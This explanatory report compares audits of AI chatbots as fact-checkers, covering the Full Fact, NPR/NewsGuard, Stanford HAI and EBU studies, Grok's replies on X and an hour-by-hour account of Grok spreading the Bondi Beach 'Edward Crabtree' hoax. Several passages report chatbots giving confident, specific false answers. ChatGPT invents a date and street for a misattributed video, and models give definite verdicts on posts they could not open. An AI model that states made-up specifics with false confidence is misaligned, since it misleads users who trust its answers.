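Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the error rates are unknown. Of the 33 errors it listed, 27 concerned pictures or videos. Typically a model accepted an AI-generated picture as real or attached a real video to the wrong event, much as chatbots did in the Tow Center's photograph test. Models also made the opposite error. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated.

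Some of the wrong answers were very specific. A video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station was circulating as footage of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT replied that the video matched a clip an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024, and named the street in Tel Aviv. A reader would probably take the date and street as signs that the chatbot had traced the video.

Of the six errors after publication, five repeated a model's earlier errors and one was new. In the new one, Grok had wrongly attributed a quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact's article appeared, Grok corrected that error but denied that he was the mayor. The articles helped a lot in other cases. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window corrected itself, and several corrected answers cited Full Fact. A chatbot that corrects itself from such an article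 is passing on a journalist's verdict, as the commercial models probably did in the PolitiFact replication.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel (an API), which differs from the consumer products. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. However, Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered before they were published.

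OpenAI also pointed out that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the image or video files. This is a stronger objection, because a model that can't open a post can't see the image or video in it. But such a model should answer that it can't see the post, and these models gave definite answers.

### Chatbots against search engines

A test published the same month was much more favourable to chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment by the American public radio network and NewsGuard. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true.

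In mid-July, NewsGuard typed the 30 questions into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, along with the AI-written summaries that all but Yandex regularly show above the links. NPR then checked whether each AI answer opened with a correct reply or challenged the false premise, whether it accurately assessed the premise or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled".

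The chatbots debunked the stories in about three-quarters of their answers, roughly 135 of 180. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

NPR found that chatbots failed less often than pages of search results, but its standards for both were lenient. It counted a page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page with one good link did not count, although the reader might click on a bad one. Similarly, one accurate remark kept a chatbot's answer from counting as a complete failure. Meta AI, for example, presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as the findings of a French magazine, and did not warn that it couldn't find official confirmation until its sixth paragraph. NPR did not count such answers as debunks, or as complete failures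 in the comparison.

The summaries above search results debunked most of the stories but did worse than the chatbots, and they failed completely more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries were mostly right, Bing's were mostly wrong, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

The rankings of individual chatbots are also uncertain. A score of 75% on 30 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, and the uncertainty is probably larger because each pair of questions is about the same story.

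It is hard to tell whether chatbots have improved since NewsGuard's earlier audits. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Part of the rise may come from fewer abstentions, since most chatbots declined many questions about news in 2024 but answered all of them in 2025. The 2026 test suggests a failure rate of about a quarter, but it used different questions and scoring rules and a different set of chatbots.

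### Why the results differ

The chatbot errors in Full Fact's August analysis mostly involved pictures and videos, while the questions in the NPR test were about stories that a chatbot could look up in text. Full Fact also reported only errors, while NPR reported the share of right answers, so a chatbot could have a long list of errors in Full Fact's analysis and still score well in NPR's test.

The claims also differed in age. Full Fact's reporters questioned the chatbots just before publishing, so a chatbot could not find their article and may often have found no other fact-check. NPR's stories were up to seven months old, and NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of each. In Full Fact's second round of questions, many wrong answers became right once an article existed, which suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

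Chatbots can answer questions about same-day news accurately when a reliable outlet has covered it and they can find the coverage. In Stanford HAI's audit, six commercial chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC News stories on the day of publication, over two weeks in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. The BBC had already published the answer to every question. A doctored picture that nobody has examined yet is much harder to check. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, of the University of Zurich, which found more errors where there were many doubtful sources and few reliable ones.

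Most of the remaining errors in the Stanford audit also came from the search. Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8%, the chatbot had not found relevant material, and in 32.7% it had answered from a source on a similar subject with different facts. For example, when asked what share of the world's merchant sailors were Indian, the chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, while the BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%. Accuracy averaged 79.3% on the Hindi questions and 89–91% on those from the other five regional services.

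The multiple-choice format made the questions easier. When the researchers had chatbots write free answers instead, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points.

Wording had an even larger effect. Over four days, the researchers added one false detail, such as a wrong attribution, to each question about the United States and Canada. The table shows how often four of the chatbots pointed out the false detail and how often their final answer was correct. All four had scored 88% to 96% on the unaltered questions.

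| Chatbot | Pointed out the false detail | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | – | 19% |

Gemini and Claude often detected the false detail but still chose a wrong answer. Grok often found the right facts without detecting that anything was wrong with the question.

The NPR test, where all six chatbots rejected the false premise about the monastery, was probably easier than the questions behind these falls. The monastery story was known propaganda, so a search for it would probably turn up articles that call it false. Articles rarely debunk a slightly wrong detail in one person's question, so a chatbot has to find the original report and compare the details itself.

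### Audits by broadcasters and others

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest audits. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

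EBU and BBC researchers found some improvement since an earlier BBC-only study, but warned against comparing the two sets of results directly. No repeat of the EBU study seems to have appeared in 2026.

The closest equivalent is a study by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, and nearly 52% of Grok's did.

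Headline figures like 45% and 90% count an answer as faulty if it fails any of several criteria, so they grow with the number of criteria. If an answer had an independent 40% chance of failing each of three criteria, 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of answers would fail at least one. The figures of 20% and 36% for factual accuracy are better evidence of whether a chatbot can check facts. Even these are rates for whole answers, which contain many statements, whereas Stanford's questions each had one correct option.

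### Grok as a fact-checker on X

On X (formerly Twitter), users can tag the chatbot Grok in a reply to any post, typically asking "is this true?", and Grok usually answers in public within seconds. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and to Perplexity's similar account between February and September 2025.

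Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. They classed 17.8% of the prompts as requests for verification and 36.6% as requests for other information. About three-quarters of the users prompted Grok only once, and most of its replies reached few people besides the user who asked.

Renault and colleagues compared Grok's verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok's public account agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Grok therefore did better through the API than in public use, whereas OpenAI and Google argued that API tests make their consumer products look worse than they are.

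Human agreement of 64% is low, which makes it a poor yardstick. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite another set of figures from the same project, covering 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok-3 was nearly as good as a professional by that measure, but the professionals disagreed with each other about 41% of the time.

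Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. They used a Claude model to classify Grok's answers, which covered 24,439 posts. Grok judged 40.0% of these posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%. Wack and Warren also gave a sample of the posts to a Perplexity model with web search. Among the posts it could resolve, the Perplexity model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Some of this agreement may come from the two models reading the same web pages.

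If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts that people question are accurate. Most benchmarks have a very different mix of true and false claims. A program that always answers "refuted" would get only about half of these posts right, and every error would lead a doubtful reader to reject a true post. A system that has learned from professional fact-checks to label most claims false is poorly suited to checking these posts.

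The answers are also hard to check. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred to reports or searches without naming any, and 9.8% gave no evidence.

X also has Community Notes, in which users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate them. X displayed a note on only 3.3% of the posts that people had asked Grok about, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. Indicator's *Grok is this true?* reports a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which found that people wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than the earlier trend predicted. If Grok is replacing the notes, it is also weakening a system that can correct Grok's own errors.

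### One error, hour by hour

On Sunday 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A widely shared video showed a bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, wrestling a gun from one of them. That night Grok told several users that the hero was "Edward Crabtree", who doesn't exist. In the table, the start time of the attack comes from Atkinson's *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (2025), and the other times come from Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025).

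| Sydney time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 6.40 pm | The attack begins. |
| 9.46 pm | An article about "Crabtree", from a website called The Daily, is on X by this time. |
| Monday, 12.20 am | Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, calls the story "AI-generated disinformation" on X. |
| 12.25 am | Grok names Crabtree as the hero. |
| The next hour or so | Grok repeats this to several users, then wavers between the two names, and later calls the story fake news. |
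| 4 am | Grok is still naming Crabtree in some replies. |

Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* describes what seems to be the exchange that started it. Two users objected to a viral post that praised Ahmed. One asked Grok for the hero's real name, and it correctly answered Ahmed. The other then gave Grok the text of the hoax article, and Grok changed its answer, replying that Crabtree had been shot twice and had pinned the attacker down until the police arrived.

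There was already good evidence against the story. The widely shared video contradicts the detail about pinning the gunman down. It shows the bystander pointing the gun at the attacker, who gets up and walks away. The article put the attack at 2.47 pm on Saturday, but it began on Sunday evening. It also named a former police commissioner as the current one. The website's address was registered that same day, and the site had only one other story. Ruser had published his warning five minutes before Grok's first reply about Crabtree.

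No single item proved who the bystander was, but together they showed that the article was worthless as a source. A fact-checker who followed AFP's rule of two independent sources would not have used it. Grok already had the correct name but replaced it with the name from one anonymous website. I think this was mainly a failure of judgement, since the evidence Grok needed to reject the story was either in the article or already on X.

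Users corrected Grok repeatedly, and its answers gradually improved until it described The Daily as a new website that was spreading misinformation. Some answers were still wrong, perhaps because Grok handles each request separately and users kept repeating the hoax to it. Information Age reported that Grok even mentioned Crabtree to someone who had asked about writing a children's book. Atkinson's fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP came out on Monday, citing the video, the time police gave for the attack and the registration date.

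Grok also misidentified genuine footage of the attack, describing the video of Ahmed as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree in a car park. AAP FactCheck's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* reports that X users attached a note calling this reply misleading. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports that Grok attributed another scene from the attack to a cyclone, and that its replies acknowledged the error only after a user pressed it to look again.

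Grok had made a similar mistake in September 2025, when it dated a new police video of a London rally to 2020. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the 'Unite the Kingdom' rally* (2025) used landmarks to show that the video was filmed on a different street from the one claimed, and the police confirmed that the footage was new.

These cases involve older versions of Grok, but the problem persisted in September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly said an altered picture from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping was authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Copilot said the evidence was insufficient.

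### What observation cannot show

An outside tester usually doesn't know which model produced an answer. Full Fact could not find out which versions people were using in apps and online, so it sampled several. Google then objected to its choice. A company can also change the model, its instructions or its search tool between tests without announcing it.

Chatbots' searches are mostly hidden too. In the Bondi case, investigators could connect Grok's answer to the hoax article only because a user had pasted the text in public. When Grok gives no source, nobody outside the company can tell whether it failed to find the right page, found it and misread it, or never searched. Citations help only partly. NPR mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Chatbots also rarely state their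 confidence as a number, so testers have to judge it from tone and can't calculate a calibration error.

It is also difficult to combine realistic questions with reliable verdicts. NPR and NewsGuard knew the right answers to their 30 questions, but Google called such queries "rare" and unrepresentative. Wack and Warren had thousands of real user questions, but no professional verdicts on most of the posts.

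Finally, companies can change the results once they hear about a test. Google told NPR that it had updated some of its answers, and DuckDuckGo said that it fixes answers users flag. The failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary. A better score on the same 30 questions today could therefore reflect better fact-checking or only fixes for those particular questions.
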